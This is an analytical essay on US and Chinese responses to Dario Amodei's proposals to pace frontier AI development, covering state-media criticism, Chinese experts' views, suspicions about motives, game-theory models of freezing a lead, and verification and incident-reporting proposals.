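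State newspapers went further, with Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily thought that Amodei, along with Altman and Elon Musk, who had backed him, wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared the three men's companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

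Amodei's third step is coordination with governments such as China's, so China Daily's complaint that he left China out is only partly right. But he also wanted the democracies to settle their own arrangements, and the steps didn't have to happen in order. Beijing could reasonably expect to receive a finished set of rules. The same article also said the US and China should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and pointed to the planned official dialogue as an opportunity.

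The essay was also badly timed. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how cooperation on frontier safety would look to Beijing while Washington restricted China's access to the computing power needed for frontier AI.

Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned in an essay published on 13 September that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws quickly and on a large scale, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. KPBS reports that he referred to the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology. Someone who sees those capabilities as a threat has reason to want the Americans to slow down, but also to want China to catch up first.

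### The Hong Kong forum

Chinese experts gave more detailed answers in early December at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he said, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. He thought regulators should restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

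Gong Ke, who runs an institute on China's AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, was closer to Amodei on the facts. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, he said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry, but he preferred continuous evaluation of models' behaviour to slowing development. He also warned that companies may not know when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is a problem for any scheme of capability levels, because a company might discover that its model belongs at a higher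 level only after building it.

The headline about "Chinese leaders" overstates what happened, since Gao, Gong and Xue advise the government but don't run it. The disagreement was also narrower than the headline implies. Amodei and Gao both oppose a general halt. Gao would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals, and Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its successors without people. The two categories overlap, though a model could help design a successor without changing its own goals. Xue's continuous evaluation would serve some of the same purposes as Amodei's embedded evaluators. The main difference is that Amodei would make developers wait even when nobody had yet found a problem with a particular model.

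### Doubts about motives on both sides

Some Americans shared Gong's suspicion of vested interests. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked for a slower one. David Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that suit it. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, noted that each stronger model costs far more than the last, so a slower race could help the leading laboratories show investors a profit.

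These critics don't need to think Anthropic is hostile to China, so distrust of a company's motives can explain part of the Chinese reaction without a security dilemma. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation because companies that shape regulation for their own benefit usually do it slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

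Beijing also has evidence specific to China. In a paper setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". The Institute for Progress recommendations include "competition with China" alongside verification and diplomacy, and propose extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations.

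Americans who oppose a slowdown expect China to take advantage of it. On the day Guo complained of fearmongering, Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reported that he also said "whoever wins AI wins". In November he accepted minimal guardrails but rejected what he called "globalist regulation". After Amodei's second essay, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) remarked sarcastically that China would surely adopt a speed limit too.

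| Who | What they expect of the other country | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | China would overtake during an American slowdown | Don't slow down |
| Amodei | An authoritarian state might build AI first | Slow down somewhat, keep the chip controls, don't pause |
| China Daily | The United States would use pacing to widen its lead | Don't accept rules that Americans write for themselves |
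| Chen Yixin | Some countries will use AI to find China's weaknesses and hold back other countries' innovation | Guard against foreign AI |

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should expect Washington to control an AI powerful enough to provide it. If China reacted by racing harder, the lead that is supposed to make American caution possible would shrink.

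### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei's figures show why he asks for both cooperation and chip controls. In September he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The United States therefore can't get a year or two from its present lead alone. It would need China to slow down as well, or a bigger lead.

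Anthropic's six-week delay equals about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that size. A 90-day waiting period that delayed the next American model by the full 90 days would use up half of a six-month lead, and a second such delay would use up the rest. This assumes that China's progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers partly copy American releases, slower American progress would slow them too.

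The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is further ahead of China than Amodei allows, particularly if the question is whether China could catch up and then push the frontier much further. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which it considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years. It concluded that safety rules would shorten that lead too little to matter. That may well be true of safety tests, but it is harder to say the same of a deliberate delay of a year or two.

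### The problem of freezing a gap

A country that is behind has a reason to refuse a freeze even if it trusts the other side completely, because a freeze would keep it behind. The assurance game can show how strong this reason has to be for the country to refuse. In the original version, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, and racing together 2, while holding back as the other raced was worth 0. If being frozen in second place lowers the weaker state's payoff by d, mutual restraint is worth only 4 − d to it.

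If q is the probability that the stronger state will hold back, restraint yields (4 − d)q on average and racing still yields 2 + q. The weaker state should hold back only if q is at least 2/(3 − d). With d = 0, the threshold is 2/3, as before. With d = 0.5 it rises to 0.8, and with d = 1 the weaker state has to be certain that the stronger state will hold back. If d is above 1, the weaker state prefers to race whatever it believes about its rival.

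How large d is for China depends on what Beijing wants from AI. China would lose a great deal from a freeze if its goal is to have the most powerful model in the world. It would lose much less from a freeze on frontier models if it mainly wants to put AI into factories and public services, as its published plans suggest, because companies could keep spreading the models they already have. Astral Codex Ten says China's strategy is to accept a lag in models for about a decade, make up for it in applications, and meanwhile try to catch up in chips. If that is right, China's loss from a freeze depends partly on whether the freeze also covers chips.

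The rule's design also matters. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on a capability test and the best Chinese model scores 90.

| Rule for both countries | What happens to the gap | Who has more reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Train nothing stronger than your present best model | It stays at 10 points | China |
| Wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next | Both advance more slowly, and the United States probably stays ahead | China, though less strongly |
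| Stop at 110 points until safeguards improve | It closes when China reaches 110 | The United States |

OpenAI's ceiling and the capability thresholds that Amodei prefers resemble the last rule, provided they apply to both countries. Such a rule is fairer to the country that is behind, but it would also let China catch up while American companies waited, which is what Trump says he fears. If the chip controls stayed in place, China would take longer to reach the ceiling, so the rule might be easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

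### Proposals that ask for less trust

Incident reporting is the least demanding proposal. Amodei and Gong both want it to be mandatory in their own countries, which each country can do regardless of what its rival does. Gong also wants the two governments to agree on which incidents their new channel covers. A late or incomplete report would do some harm, but neither country would lose its place in the race because of it.

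Testing is harder to share because the two sides need a measure that means the same thing in both countries. OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct word a 1 in 16 chance has a perplexity of 16 on that word. If another model reads the word as two fragments and gives each a 1 in 4 chance, its perplexity is 4, although both models gave the whole word the same chance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that comparison is difficult because laboratories calculate the figure differently. The two countries could agree on one text and one way of counting, but each would then learn how close the other was, which can be dangerous according to the race models.

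Reciprocal visibility would let each country see some of the other's safety work. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check that a company observes its waiting period, which outsiders can't see because the company would be using the model only on its own computers. But thezvi reports that American laboratories, to protect their intellectual property, have not given even American evaluators the full access they promised. They would hardly offer more to a Chinese official, and Chinese scholars have objected to intrusive audits of their own companies. In a more modest version, evaluators would inspect companies only in their own country, and the two countries would exchange summaries. Each government would then have to trust evaluators who answer to the other side.

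A verifiable limit on training would let the two countries rely partly on measurement instead of trust. Fist and colleagues want to speed up verification technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other, and say policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious countries. This is the right aim for a US–China agreement, but both sides have to accept the technology, and Beijing already distrusts chip tracking.

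### Did suspicion cause the refusals?

American advocates of pacing say they want to stay ahead of China, so Beijing is correct on that point. The stronger claim that safety is only a pretext looks doubtful, because a company that cared only about holding China back would probably not delay its own next model, as Anthropic did. The delay is imperfect evidence of Anthropic's motives, though, since the company continued smaller-scale research and its shares rose on the day of the announcement.

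It is less clear that Beijing's suspicion caused its refusal to slow down. On 16 July, two months before Amodei's first essay, spokesman Lin Jian said that China was committed to "coordinating both development and security" and opposed technological blockades (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026). At the forum, Gao cited development as his reason, and Gong cited evidence and market forces. Neither reportedly said that China had to keep going because of the United States. They may have avoided saying so at an international meeting, but their stated reasons fit policies China had before anyone proposed pacing.

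Disbelief in the danger explains only part of the Chinese position. Premier Li Qiang warned in June of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, and Xue thinks self-improvement has started. A person can accept both points and still doubt that the danger is close enough to justify a delay. Astral Codex Ten's claim that "the Chinese" don't really believe in superintelligence is too general, but it may describe many officials.

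It is not yet clear whether the American belief that China would use a pause to overtake the United States is correct, since neither government is known to have offered the other a verified mutual limit. Commercial interests also favour continuing. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, and his company sells the chips that a faster race requires. The dates so far do not suggest a spiral, because Trump and China's Foreign Ministry rejected different parts of Amodei's argument on the same day in September, so neither rejection is likely to have caused the other. The Hong Kong remarks could still contribute to a spiral if Americans who read that "Chinese leaders" refuse to slow down take this as proof of a race.

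thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, and suspects that his answer would be no. The same question would be useful in Beijing, with the chip controls as an explicit part of it. An official who would accept a verified limit on both countries is held back by distrust, which inspections could reduce. One who would still refuse has some other reason, such as growth, profit or the wish to be first.
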